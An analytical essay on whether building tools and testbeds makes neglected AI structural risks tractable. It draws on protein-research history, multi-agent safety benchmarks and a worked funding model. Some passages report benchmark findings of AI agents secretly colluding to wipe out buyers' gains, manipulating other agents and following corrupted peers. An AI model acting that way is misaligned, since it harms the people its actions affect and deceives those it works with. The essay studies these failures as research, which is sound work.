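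These results do not show how much difference the tools made. The researchers had grants to study neglected proteins, so some papers would have followed even if the tools were useless. Sharma also charts papers by people outside the programme, but does not compare them with papers on similar proteins that the programme did not cover. She expected much of the small grants' impact to come later. NCATS, one of the NIH centres involved, lists its July 2025 retrospective on its page *Illuminating the Druggable Genome (IDG)*. The retrospective's headline still describes the programme as "a Foundation for the Future".

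Even the programme's measure of ignorance can mislead. Pharos classes a protein as "dark" if it has no known drug or active molecule and meets at least two of three conditions: very few papers, fewer than three notes on its function, and fewer than 50 available antibodies. A supplier could move some proteins out of this class by selling more antibodies, without anybody learning what the proteins do. A funder who counts new benchmarks as progress on structural risk would also be mistaking new tools for new knowledge.

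Scientists from the programme blamed poor publicity for part of the neglect. *Far away from the lamppost* (Oprea, Jan and colleagues, 2018), their reply to Stoeger's team, pointed out that some projects had been making reagents and data for more than a decade while many researchers did not know about them. A project that breeds mice lacking one gene at a time had already investigated 47% of the 500 genes that Stoeger's team listed as understudied. Oprea and colleagues meant this as a defence of such projects, but it also shows that a tool can exist for years while very few people work in the field.

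They also describe a "catch 22": funders prefer genes that people already know a lot about. This is close to the charge of circularity against AI researchers. The programme was meant to break the loop, but it may have been too small. *The era of high-quality chemical probes* puts the average cost of a probe at more than $2 million, so the programme's whole budget would have bought fewer than 50. Only 795 of roughly 20,000 human proteins have small-molecule tools that meet minimal standards.

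### When partial data makes searchers do worse

All this evidence concerns whether tools attract researchers, but tools can also attract researchers to the wrong place. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which accurate information makes a group of rational searchers worse off.

Several people choose among projects worth a low amount L, a medium amount M or a high amount H, with probabilities p<sub>L</sub>, p<sub>M</sub> and p<sub>H</sub>. They choose one after another in each of two periods. After the first period, everyone learns what each chosen project was worth, and in the second, anyone may switch to the best one found. People who pick the same project each get its full value.

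Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one particular project is worth M. A searcher who tries an unknown project instead expects to lose something in the first period, but may find a better project for the second. She stays with the known project if the expected loss is greater than the expected gain:

M − (p<sub>L</sub>L + p<sub>M</sub>M + p<sub>H</sub>H) > p<sub>H</sub> × (H − M)

In one of the paper's examples, five people choose among five projects, each worth 0, 6 or 15 with probabilities of 70%, 10% and 20%. One project is already known to be worth 6. An unknown project is worth 3.6 on average, so a person who tries one expects to earn 2.4 less in the first period. She has a 20% chance of earning 9 more in the second period, an expected gain of 1.8. Since this is less than 2.4, she stays with the known project. Everyone else does the same, and each person earns 12 over the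 two periods. If she had explored, all five people could have used what she found, for a combined expected gain of 9 in the second period.

Without the information, the five would have spread out over all the projects and then moved to the best. Each would have expected to earn 3.6 in the first period and about 11 in the second, or 14.6 in total. Knowing about a fairly good project reduces the group's earnings by almost a fifth.

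This happens only under three conditions. The known project has to be good enough for each person to settle for it, but not so good that settling is best for the group. High-value projects have to be rare enough that people won't look for them anyway, but not so rare that the group is right to settle. People must also be able to share in one another's discoveries. Science roughly fits this last condition, since follow-on papers get about 79% as many citations as the papers that were first.

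Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model online with 180 participants in Vienna in December 2024. Groups of five searched five mountains for gems. Each mountain had a 60% chance of hiding a topaz, 20% a ruby and 20% a diamond, worth for example 1, 6 and 11. In some rounds the players saw what one mountain contained before they started. A topaz made no significant difference and a diamond helped a great deal. A ruby did harm, though less when the researchers limited how many players could profit from the same mountain:

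| Players who could profit from one mountain | Effect of showing a ruby on group earnings | On the share of hidden mountains explored | On the chance of finding a diamond, if there was one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | About 5% lower | 38.6 percentage points lower | 56% lower |
| 3 | No significant change | About 20 points lower | 24.5 points lower, on weaker evidence |
| 1 | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |

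With all five sharing, earnings fell only slightly because a ruby is a decent result. Someone looking only at earnings would hardly have noticed that the players had become much worse at finding diamonds.

Hoelzemann and colleagues also examined several thousand diseases, because their experiment had tested students searching for imaginary gems rather than scientists doing research. They compared diseases whose strongest genetic lead known in 2000 was of medium strength with diseases that had only weak leads. Those with medium-strength leads were less likely to get a breakthrough later. The working paper has not been peer-reviewed, and it puts the difference at 16 percentage points in the abstract but 11 in the main results, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

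The effect was largest, at 17 points, for the diseases with the fewest researchers, and not significant for those with the most. That is worrying for structural risk, which has very few researchers. The first popular benchmark in a small field could determine what most of its researchers do, and if it measures something only moderately useful, there may be nobody left to look elsewhere. Wentworth made a similar complaint about alignment research, but in this model researchers don't have to avoid hard problems for the group to search too little. It happens even though each of them makes a sensible choice.

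### Papers without progress

Tangier disease and Gardner syndrome together provide the closest example in this literature of a tool that brought papers but little progress. People with Tangier disease have extremely low levels of HDL, the "good" cholesterol. In 1982 researchers found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1, and much of the later work followed that lead. The cause is a different gene, ABCA1, which nobody identified until 1999. For Gardner syndrome, which causes growths in the colon, the early leads were all weak, so researchers looked more widely and found the gene in 1991. The two diseases had similar numbers of papers, so anyone judging by paper counts would have rated the two fields as equally productive, even though the Tangier gene was found eight years later.

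The tool here is the laboratory mouse. Human genes with a counterpart in mice are cheaper to study. They appear in the literature 2.6 years earlier on average, and researchers were about 27% more likely to have explored them before 2000. APOA1 has such a counterpart, which probably helped draw researchers to it. But Hoelzemann and colleagues chose the two diseases to illustrate their theory, and many other things could explain an eight-year gap between them. Their wider comparison also measures success imperfectly. They define a breakthrough by a score that rises with the number and credibility of the sources supporting a gene's link to a disease, so a gene's popularity can raise its score.

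The receptor and kinase studies measure even less of what an estimator needs, because they count papers, not the share of a problem solved. Isserlin and colleagues note that relatively few drug targets found through the genome have led to approved drugs. Richardson and colleagues report that for most diseases the number of papers on a gene has little to do with the strength of the genome-wide evidence for it. In Alzheimer's disease, 44% of the genes that an NIH initiative had identified as promising targets had never appeared in the title or abstract of a paper on the disease.

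Approved drugs and clinical trials are better measures than paper counts. *An online GPCR drug discovery resource* (Caroli, Andreassen and colleagues, 2025) counts both for one of the three families in the NIH programme. Approved drugs act on 121 of its receptors, and companies are testing drugs for 30 more. To learn what tools contributed, researchers would have to compare receptors that got good tools with similar ones that did not, and wait for the drugs. People presumably count papers because this could take decades.

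As an invented example, suppose a testbed raises the number of researchers on a structural risk from 10 to 40, and each doubling of useful effort removes 2% of the expected harm. If everyone works on the part that matters, two doublings remove 4%. If 20 of the 30 newcomers work on whatever the testbed makes easiest to measure, and that part doesn't matter, useful effort only doubles and the gain is 2%. If the ten original researchers also switch to the easily measured part, only ten people work on the part that matters, as before, and the field may publish four times as many papers without reducing the harm any further.

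A good tool can also make each researcher more productive, which would raise all of these figures. Paper counts cannot show that increase in productivity either. Anyone estimating a tool's effect therefore has to predict separately how many people it will attract and what they will be able to do with it. Biology offers much better evidence about how many people a tool will attract.

### From proteins to institutions

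Some of this should carry over to structural risk because academics in any field need results before their grants run out, and reviewers like proposals that build on familiar work. A tool that works well and is open to everyone should attract more people than one that only its makers can use. But the receptor result is closer to an upper limit than an average. The orphan receptors were exciting when researchers discovered them, drug companies hoped to profit from them, and thousands of trained biologists could start using a new probe almost immediately. There is no comparable workforce ready to use a measure of how much influence citizens have over the state.

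The comparison is much weaker for what researchers can do with the tools. A probe changes the protein itself, so a biologist can switch a receptor off in fifty dishes of cells and leave it on in fifty others. Most proposed tools for structural risk only let researchers observe or simulate. A dataset on corporate decisions could show that companies with human-oversight rules delegate less to AI, but those companies may have been more cautious to begin with. Because there are only a handful of leading AI developers, researchers may never have enough cases for a good comparison.

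Companies, unlike receptors, can also react to research about them. If regulators judge companies by the share of decisions that humans make, a company can have an employee approve each of the AI's decisions without reading it. The measure then becomes less accurate because regulators are using it. Its designers would have to keep checking it against something harder to fake, such as how often employees overrule the AI.

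A molecule that works in mice may fail in people, but biologists can run a clinical trial to find out. A researcher who finds that simulated companies stop racing under a new rule can't run an equivalent test unless real companies or governments agree to try the rule, and their reluctance may be the problem the researcher set out to solve.

The biological cases are therefore most useful as a guide to research on interacting AI agents, where a laboratory can rerun an experiment with one rule changed. For a race between companies or the declining influence of voters, they suggest that good tools would attract some researchers, but they provide almost no evidence that those researchers would reduce the risk.

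## Checking what tools for structural risk have achieved so far

Some structural risks now have testbeds, so anyone estimating tractability can look at what happened after those testbeds were introduced instead of reasoning from the protein example. Most of the results concern how AI agents treat one another in software. Researchers have far less to work with when studying companies racing to release a model or citizens losing influence over a state.

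### A short history of the testbeds

Researchers use Melting Pot, which DeepMind released in 2021, to measure how well agents trained by trial and error do with unfamiliar partners in small simulated worlds. In GovSim, released in 2024, language models share a resource, such as a stock of fish, and lose it if they take too much. In both, a group can do badly even though no agent malfunctions or is malicious.

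*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) surveys what could go wrong when many advanced agents interact. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude, for example by keeping prices high. According to the survey, these risks were neglected because groups of advanced agents were still rare or worked in tightly controlled places like automated warehouses, and because researchers had not yet solved the simpler problem of making one agent safe. The survey calls for better tests and simulations, but it doesn't attribute the neglect to a lack of them or to a belief that the problems are hopeless. People in the field therefore explain the neglect of this part of structural risk differently from the critics.

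Many tests of multi-agent risk soon appeared. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* covers 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. Nine of them have multi-agent risk as a primary focus, more than any other category of risk in the survey. One of the nine dates from 2024, six from 2025 and two from early 2026. The survey omits GovSim and *GT-HarmBench*, so the true number of multi-agent testbeds is higher.

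However, several of the nine have little to do with structure. In at least four, the harm starts with an attacker or a corrupted agent. For example, PsySafe gave some agents malicious personalities and found that the other agents followed their lead. A danger that mostly disappears when nobody corrupts an agent is a misuse risk by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's counterfactual test.

Other benchmarks come closer to testing structural risk. In ColludeBench, agents that secretly colluded in simulated markets wiped out the buyers' gain from trade. In MAGPIE, agents had to share enough information to finish a task while keeping other information private. Gemini 2.5 Pro manipulated other agents in 38% of cases, although nobody had set up an attack. All nine benchmarks run in isolated test environments with limited tools, and none tests how failures spread through agents in real use. Only two had passed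 peer review by early 2026.

Researchers still rely on written scenarios to study harm to a whole society. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) works through two: an electricity grid whose trading agents might copy one another or quietly keep prices high, and a welfare system whose agents gradually start scoring citizens. The paper describes research on such risks as only beginning.

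### How GT-HarmBench turns risks into games

*GT-HarmBench* is the nearest thing to a measurement of tractability for structural risk, because its makers tested remedies as well as failures. They built it in four steps:

1. They took 1,612 entries from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. GPT-5.1, a language model, judged that 604 of these involved real strategic interaction between several parties.
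2. GPT-5.1 matched each of the 604 to whichever of six simple two-player games might fit it. The average risk fitted three games, which gave 1,816 pairs.
3. For each pair, it wrote a scenario from both players' points of view, with two options each and a numerical payoff for every outcome.
4. It graded the scenarios for realism and for how well they matched the game. The researchers kept the 1,535 that scored at least 8 out of 10 on both.

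In one scenario, a defence minister must choose between accepting verifiable limits on autonomous weapons and speeding up their deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 advised accepting the limits, and Grok 4.1 Fast advised speeding up deployment.

The same model sorted the risks, wrote the scenarios and graded its own work, which is a reason for caution. The researchers also made some independent checks. Two people separately identified the game behind each of 30 scenarios and agreed with each other on 26. In all but five of the 1,535 scenarios, the payoffs have the order that the game requires. These checks show that the scenarios are well-formed games, but they can't show that the real risks have the same structure.

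That matters because a risk's tractability may depend on which game it is. Being able to verify a rival's safety tests could be enough to resolve a Stag Hunt, where each side would hold back if it were sure the other would, but not a Prisoner's Dilemma, like the earlier example of two developers who each gain by launching early. The benchmark can present the same risk as either game, so it doesn't show which one real developers are playing.

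### How the models scored

The researchers asked 15 models to recommend an action for each player, usually with the same model advising both sides. A model succeeded if its two recommendations produced the highest total payoff. On average the models succeeded in 61% of scenarios.

| Game | What makes it difficult | Scenarios | Average success | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Each side gains by defecting, whatever the other does | 490 | 47% | 2% to 98% |
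| Chicken | Each side wants the other to give way, and disaster follows if neither does | 379 | 77% | 36% to 92% |
| Stag Hunt | Cooperation is best for both, but risky if the other side doesn't cooperate | 317 | 57% | 20% to 85% |
| Coordination | Both sides need to pick the same option | 180 | 80% | 50% to 92% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Both want to match, but they prefer different options | 141 | 47% | 23% to 68% |
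| No Conflict | Nothing; the researchers included it as a check | 28 | 100% | 96% to 100% |

Overall success ranged from 33% for Qwen3 30B to 87% for Claude Opus 4.5, and more capable models did not consistently score higher. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current models.

Small changes in how the games were presented had large effects on the models' choices. Adding the payoffs to the story as numbers lowered success in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken by about 11 percentage points. When the models saw only the payoffs, without the story, they chose the self-interested option in about 91% of Prisoner's Dilemmas. A company could therefore get more aggressive advice from the same model by describing its situation as a table of numbers.

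Success also fell by six points on average when the two sides used different models, and the most cooperative models lost the most. This suggests a structural problem that better training of one model won't fix. If a company finds that rivals keep exploiting its AI adviser's concessions, it can switch to a tougher adviser. Even if every developer offered a cooperative model, customers might still prefer a tougher one.

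### What the remedies achieved

The researchers then tried five remedies on six of the models, which succeeded in 62% of games without help. They added a passage to each scenario saying the players could exchange non-binding messages, sign binding contracts, sign contracts with penalties, pay each other, or take private advice from a trusted mediator.

All five remedies raised the average success rate. Contracts added only three percentage points, while the mediator added 31, bringing success to 93%. The mediator cut the failure rate from 38% to 7%, eliminating about 82% of failures, compared with about 8% for contracts. Averaged over the remedies, DeepSeek V3.2 gained 31 points and GPT-5 Mini only four.

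Two of the remedies, messages and contracts, made Chicken more dangerous. Models often pressed ahead when a message or contract suggested that the other side would give way. The share of games that ended in disaster because both sides pressed ahead rose from 6% to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. I think this is the most useful result in the study, because a funder might otherwise have paid for a hotline between rivals without suspecting that it could make things worse, and a simulation can reveal this at very little cost.

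Treating the mediator's 82% as the share of the problem solved would overstate progress, because the researchers only had to write that a trusted mediator existed. Two rival states would have to create one, agree on its powers and keep trusting it during a crisis, which may be most of the problem.

The 82% may also partly reflect obedience. If the models would just as readily have followed a mediator who recommended the worse outcome, they were following instructions rather than learning to cooperate.

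The games also leave out features that could make real conflicts easier or harder to resolve. Each pair plays only once, whereas in repeated dealings people remember who cheated, which can sustain cooperation. Both players have the same options, unlike a regulator and a company. The models only give advice and don't act for themselves. The benchmark's makers acknowledge all of this and chose simple games because results are easier to compare across them.

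### A developer race in miniature

There is now a very simplified testbed for races between developers too. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play a game that Domingos and Han had already run with human players. Two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe round moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe round by 1.5. Unsafe rounds also have a higher immediate payoff. Against a safe rival, for example, the payoff is 2.4 for an unsafe round and 1 for a safe one.

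The race lasts at least five rounds, and from then on it has a 20% chance of ending after each round. The company in front wins a prize of 100, or the two share it if they are level. But the winner may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of this is

maximum risk × (unsafe rounds ÷ total rounds)

where the researchers set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90%. A company that finishes behind never faces a setback, however reckless it was.

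These rules let us work out what a company can expect from a nine-round race, the average length, if its rival plays safe throughout:

| What the company does | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe in every round | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe in one round | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Unsafe in every round | 109 | 49 | 12 |

Being reckless in every round is a bad strategy at the two higher levels of risk. A single unsafe round is still very profitable, because it wins the whole prize with at most a 10% chance of a setback. Proof that racing endangers the winner might therefore stop the worst behaviour without stopping the race. This conclusion assumes a winner-takes-all prize, but real markets often leave room for the company in second place.

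Before interpreting the models' choices, Pham and colleagues tested whether the models understood the game. Models could recall the rules well and still lose track of the position or miscalculate their expected payoff. Their choices could also change when the researchers supplied the correct arithmetic or changed the codes for the two actions, although neither altered the game. Without these checks, an arithmetic mistake might have been misread as a preference for risk.

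The seven models did not share a strategy. Some with similar overall rates of unsafe play responded quite differently to a rival's last move or to falling behind. In races with three to five companies, adding competitors did not consistently increase unsafe play. The researchers call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and prompts they tested.

Researchers can now produce and measure a simple race between models, but any rule that slows the models would still need to be tested with real companies.

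### Measuring the loss of human influence

Gradual disempowerment has no comparable testbed, and researchers don't yet agree on what one should measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that, even for military systems alone, the idea needs a formal framework that defines it. Methods of detecting it could follow once the concept is clearer. If that's right, the concept has to be defined first, and a funder who pays for a dataset now may get one that measures the wrong thing.

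In the largest measurement so far, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that they could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate and severe cases became more common in user-submitted feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not establish why. Users also rated these conversations more highly than average.

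The ratings suggest an incentive problem, because a company that trains its models to please users may make the models more disempowering without intending to. Sharma and McCain did the study at Anthropic, which has conversation logs that outside researchers usually lack.

But this is a different problem from the one Kulveit and colleagues described. Sharma and colleagues say they chose this form of disempowerment because it was "tractable to investigate", and privacy rules limited them to single conversations. They call the loss of influence over the economy and the state more permanent and structural. On their measure, a woman who understands her situation perfectly, knows what she values and votes accordingly is fully empowered, even if her government no longer needs her work and ignores her vote.

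The two could still be connected, though nobody can test that with single conversations. The researchers suggest that people working with AI may outcompete people working alone, and that if their joint output reflects the users' values poorly, a growing share of the economy will too.

Some work on gradual disempowerment may need no new tools. A few months after the original paper, one of Kulveit's co-authors listed research projects that included studying how the printing press shifted power, asking when property rights have broken down, and choosing indicators of human influence. The co-author expected that a motivated, clever undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours.

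If so, a first attempt takes very little time to set up. Fifty projects at 20 hours each would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's time. This counts against both the charge of circularity, since anyone with a free weekend could start to break the loop, and the claim that nothing can be done.

But useful progress on an essay is far from a solution. The same list includes a formal theory of how a society and its members shape each other's values. Its author thought this extremely hard and guessed that it might have to wait for advanced, aligned AI. The co-author also offered to comment on the first ten one-page plans sent in, and had received seven when the post was last updated. Seven is encouraging for an unpaid offer, but too few to show how many researchers would stay.

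### How a tool can shrink a problem

A new tool usually measures only part of a problem. This does harm only when people start calling that part by the name of the whole problem.

Suppose an estimator thinks that interactions between software agents account for 20% of the expected harm from structural risk, races between companies for 50% and the loss of human influence for 30%. Research with testbeds then halves the harm from interactions between software agents, which solves 10% of the whole problem. If everyone now uses "structural risk" to mean only those interactions, they will report that half of it is solved. An estimator who combines that 50% with the importance of the original problem will overstate the benefit fivefold.

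Something similar can happen without any tool. The co-author who drew up the list of projects noticed that some readers took gradual disempowerment to be mainly about competition, which might lead them to think that dealing with competition would be enough. A benchmark for races could strengthen that impression, because it would give people a score only for competition.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that this kind of narrowing is common. About 81% test only for known dangers specified in advance, and 68% use single-turn exchanges with a model. Designers turn an abstract idea like safety into prompts and then turn the answers into a score, and the link to real harm can weaken at each step. The reviewers warn that good scores can create a false sense of security and distract people from systemic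 risks.

Yu and colleagues recommend combining a test score with evidence about how often the situation arises in real use and how much damage it does. In one rough example, a model reproduced copyrighted material in 0.6% of tests. They multiplied this by estimates of how often users make such requests, how often an infringement leads to a lawsuit, how many queries the platform receives and how much it would have to pay. The result was about $10,000 a year for a medium-sized platform. Each factor is uncertain, but readers can see which ones they disagree with.

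An estimator can do the same with the mediator. Suppose that advice from AI models decides the outcome of 5% of the confrontations between companies or states that could end badly for everyone. If all of these are equally serious, a remedy that removes 82% of the models' failures would prevent about 4% of the bad outcomes. Nobody knows the real share, and it could become much larger as companies let AI agents negotiate for them. Until someone measures it, an estimator can infer little from the 82% about how much of the risk a mediator would remove.

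Benchmarks can also disagree with each other. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* ran 12 models on four agent benchmarks and found no sign that these ranked the models alike, with agreement of 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some disagreement is reasonable because the four test different dangers, and none has multi-agent risk as its main subject. Still, it would be unwise to judge progress on structural risk from a single benchmark.

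The best check is to compare a testbed with the thing it represents. Hammond and colleagues ask for studies of how well tests and simulations match real deployments. Price-setting would be a good place to start, because companies already compete in many markets and economists can observe the prices. If a simulation predicts which markets will see prices rise after companies adopt AI agents, that is a reason to trust it about collusion, though trusting it about an arms race would take further evidence.

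### Whether the tools caused the growth in research

Work on interacting agents has clearly grown, but the timing gives little support to anyone who would defend the charge by crediting the first testbeds. Melting Pot came out in 2021, and eight of the nine multi-agent benchmarks in the 2026 survey date from 2025 or later. Melting Pot was built for agents trained by trial and error, so it may have been the wrong tool for people studying language models. As with the nuclear receptors, having a tool that suits the work could matter more than just having a tool.

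The growth in multi-agent research has other good explanations. Companies began to deploy AI agents widely, which removed one of the two reasons that Hammond and his co-authors gave for the neglect. Incidents in 2026 involving many agents acting together also made the danger easier to take seriously. The number of agent safety benchmarks of all kinds rose from two in 2023 to 40 by March 2026, so multi-agent research may just have grown along with the rest. Better language models also made it possible to simulate hundreds of interacting agents, and companies did not build those models to help researchers study structural risk.

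Funding probably helped as well. *GT-HarmBench* had support from Coefficient Giving, the AI Safety Fund and the Cooperative AI Foundation, among others, so some funders were willing to pay for work on at least this part of structural risk. It is unclear from the grants whether these funders ignored low estimates of tractability or never made any.

To separate these causes, someone would have to compare topics that received the same publicity but different tools. Collusion between agents has several benchmarks, whereas the 2026 survey found none for failures that cascade through agents in real use. Wider deployment and the recent incidents should have raised interest in both. Suppose papers on collusion, not counting those that introduce a benchmark, rose from 10 a year to 40, and papers on cascading failures rose from 10 to 25. The shared causes would then account for 15 of the added papers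 on each topic, and the tools might explain the other 15 on collusion.

Even those 15 might have another cause, because people may have built benchmarks for collusion because interest in it was already rising. This would be less likely if papers on the two topics had grown at the same rate before the benchmarks appeared. A funder could get better evidence by listing eight neglected topics for which a team could build a tool, then choosing four at random to fund first.

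The comparison should count remedies that worked in practice, as well as papers. For collusion, researchers could count remedies that worked in a simulation and then lowered prices in a real market. For races between developers, they could count rules that worked in a game and then led real companies to test their models for longer.

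## Calculating whether to pay for tools first

Few funders can wait years for an experiment that compares topics with and without tools. But they can avoid committing all their money based on a guess by paying for the tool first, seeing whether it works, and then choosing where to spend the rest.

### A calculation in two stages

The numbers in this example are imaginary. A funder has $10 million. Each $1 million she gives to an established field lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, for instance from 10% to 9.99%. Spent on a neglected structural risk, $1 million lowers the chance by 0.002 points with today's tools and would lower it by 0.05 points with a new tool that worked. The tool would cost $4 million and has a 30% chance of working. In every case, the tenth million does as much as the first. These figures already combine a problem's importance with how much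 of it the money would solve, so she shouldn't multiply them by neglectedness.

- If she gives everything to the established field, she gets 10 × 0.01 = 0.10 points.
- If she gives everything to the neglected problem and builds no tool, she gets 10 × 0.002 = 0.02 points.
- If she builds the tool first, she has $6 million left. That achieves 0.30 points if the tool works. If it fails, she moves the $6 million to the established field and gets 0.06 points. The expected result is 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.7 × 0.06 = 0.132 points.

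Building first is the best option, even though the tool will probably fail and the neglected problem looks five times worse than the established field today.

To find the lowest probability at which building is worthwhile, she sets the two results equal:

p × 0.30 + (1 − p) × 0.06 = 0.10

This gives p ≈ 0.17. For a budget B, a tool that costs C, a yield of e in the established field and a yield of t with a working tool, the break-even probability is

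[C ÷ (B − C)] × [e ÷ (t − e)]

Constant returns are a generous assumption here. Suppose that even with a working tool, the neglected problem has only $3 million worth of good projects, so she has to give the other $3 million to the established field. Success then brings 0.18 points instead of 0.30, and the expected result of building the tool falls to 0.096, slightly worse than ignoring the problem. She needs at least $3.3 million worth of good projects to break even, so before paying for the tool, she should list the projects she would fund if it works.

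### What the 30% contains

The tool works only if a team builds it and it makes the problem easier. If the team has a 75% chance of building it, and the funder thinks the problem has a 40% chance of being tool-limited rather than hard in itself, the chance that the tool works is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3.

She learns these two things at different times. When the team finishes, she can test the tool, but she may need a year or more of research to discover that the problem is hard anyway. Suppose she has to spend another $2 million to find that out:

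| What happens | Chance | Points |
|---|---|---|
| The team can't build the tool | 25% | 0.06 |
| The tool works, but the problem is hard in itself | 45% | 0.044 |
| The tool works and research speeds up | 30% | 0.30 |

The expected result is now about 0.125 points instead of 0.132. Building still wins, but by less.

She can also gain by checking for failure early. If a $1 million prototype would expose half of the failures, she could save the other $3 million in those cases. In the simpler version of the example, where she recognises every failure by the time the tool is finished, this raises the expected result from 0.132 to about 0.143.

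### Why small funders should usually not build alone

With $5 million, the same funder would have $1 million left after paying for the tool. Her expected result would be 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.022 points, compared with 0.05 from the established field. Even if the tool were certain to work, she would only match the established field's 0.05 points.

| Budget | Established field | Build first | Build first, per $1 million | Break-even probability |
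|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 0.05 | 0.022 | 0.004 | 1.00 |
| $10 million | 0.10 | 0.132 | 0.013 | 0.17 |
| $20 million | 0.20 | 0.352 | 0.018 | 0.06 |
| $50 million | 0.50 | 1.012 | 0.020 | 0.02 |

Two funders can therefore agree on every fact about a problem and still be right to make opposite decisions. The dividing line in this example is a budget of about $7.3 million. Above it, each extra $1 million spent on the plan achieves as much as the one before, but the average achieved per $1 million keeps rising because the cost of the tool is spread over more research.

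The common rule of thumb that each dollar should go wherever it does the most good fails for a tool that is useless until it is fully funded. Neither the first dollar nor the second million towards a $4 million tool does any good by itself, so a funder who follows the rule will never build one. Paying for half the tool as a hedge is worse, because the funder loses the money and gets no tool. If a tool is worth paying for, someone should usually pay for all of it.

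### Pooling money

Two funders with $5 million each would achieve 0.10 points in total in the established field, or 0.132 if they pooled their money and built the tool, but neither should start building it alone.

The decision gets harder when ten funders have $1 million each and must choose among ten equally promising tools. Each would back any tool that the others also backed, but if they choose separately, they may finish none. They can avoid this with conditional pledges, where a third party holds the money and returns it if the total falls short by a set date. They could also hold a donor lottery, in which they pool their money and one of them, drawn at random, decides how to spend it. For a funder with $5 million, a 50% chance of controlling $10 million is worth 0.066 points, compared with 0.05 for giving her own money to the established field.

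Funders have started to pool money for research on interacting agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* describes a joint call for proposals with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) puts the total at up to $10 million and lists "sandboxes and testbeds" first among four priorities. It cites the lack of tools to predict, measure and monitor group behaviour as one reason for the call.

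The largest grant is $1 million over one or two years, so several teams would have to build a $4 million tool in parts. Applicants must also explain why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem, which should keep the money away from tools that companies would build anyway. The grants can't pay for lobbying or for research that aims to promote a particular policy. This restriction matters little for a simulator of trading agents, but in a race between developers, it may be necessary to get a government to require the tool's use once it works, and the grants can't fund that.

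### Counting other people's money

A working tool may also persuade other funders to shift money from the established field to the neglected problem. If they shift $20 million, and each $1 million gains 0.04 points, the total gain is 0.8 points. With a 30% chance of success, that adds 0.24 points to the expected value of building. The $5 million funder now expects 0.262 points from building instead of 0.022, compared with 0.05 from not building. A shift of about $2.3 million would be enough to make the two options equal.

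More than nine-tenths of her result now comes from money she doesn't control, so she should check that part most carefully. She needs to know whose money it is, whether they would have moved it anyway, and what they would stop funding. If the $20 million would otherwise have funded work that achieved 0.03 points per $1 million, the gain would be only 0.4 points. Probes did seem to draw biologists to neglected receptors, but those biologists already knew how to use the probes. The best evidence is probably a written commitment in which the other funders specify, before she builds anything, what result would persuade them.

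Funders can also easily count the same followers more than once. Suppose four funders each put $1 million towards the tool, and it can't go ahead without all four. Without any one of the grants, the 0.24 points would be lost. But if each funder credits her own grant with all 0.24 points, she should be willing to pay up to $24 million, which is what 0.24 points would cost in the established field. Together the four would pay up to $96 million for something worth $24 million. They should do the calculation once, for the whole group and the whole cost.

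Teams working on different problems can also count the same money more than once. If five teams are building tools for five neglected problems like this one, and each expects the same $20 million to follow, the gains they claim add up to 1.2 points. But the money can move only once, so it can gain at most 0.8 points. If the five tools succeed or fail independently, there is an 83% chance that at least one works, and the expected gain is about 0.67 points.

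A failed tool can also help other funders if somebody publishes the failure. Saving another funder from spending $4 million on the same failed approach is worth 0.04 points.

### When there is less time

Setting up takes time as well as money. Suppose that the $10 million funder spends $2 million a year, that building the tool takes the first two years, and that research stops being useful once dangerous AI systems arrive.

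| Years until dangerous systems arrive | Established field | Build first |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.044 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.088 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.132 |

Paying for tools first takes about three years and eight months to overtake funding the established field. A funder who expects to have less time than that could spend faster, but doubling a team's budget may not halve the time it takes to build and test a tool.

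Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* applies similar reasoning to other kinds of work. Detailed plans that use existing techniques look most valuable if time is short, while outreach to students looks much less valuable if transformative AI arrives in 2027 than in 2035 or 2045. But according to the paper, it isn't obvious that people should concentrate on short timelines.

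A funder can also plan for more than one date. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that nobody knows when AI will begin to transform the world, and that plans should take this uncertainty seriously. In the example, suppose the funder thinks there is a 60% chance that she has three years and a 40% chance that she has five. If she plans only for the likelier date, she will choose the established field. But across both dates, building has a slightly higher expected result, 0.079 points compared with 0.076 for the established field, because its advantage in the five-year scenario makes up for its disadvantage in the three-year one.

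A sharp deadline also suits some structural risks better than others. A deadline may be reasonable for a race to build the first system of some dangerous kind. But humans would lose influence over the economy and the state gradually, and a way to measure that influence could still be useful halfway through. An estimator who applies the same cut-off date to both problems will undervalue slow work on the second, unless she thinks the loss becomes irreversible very early.

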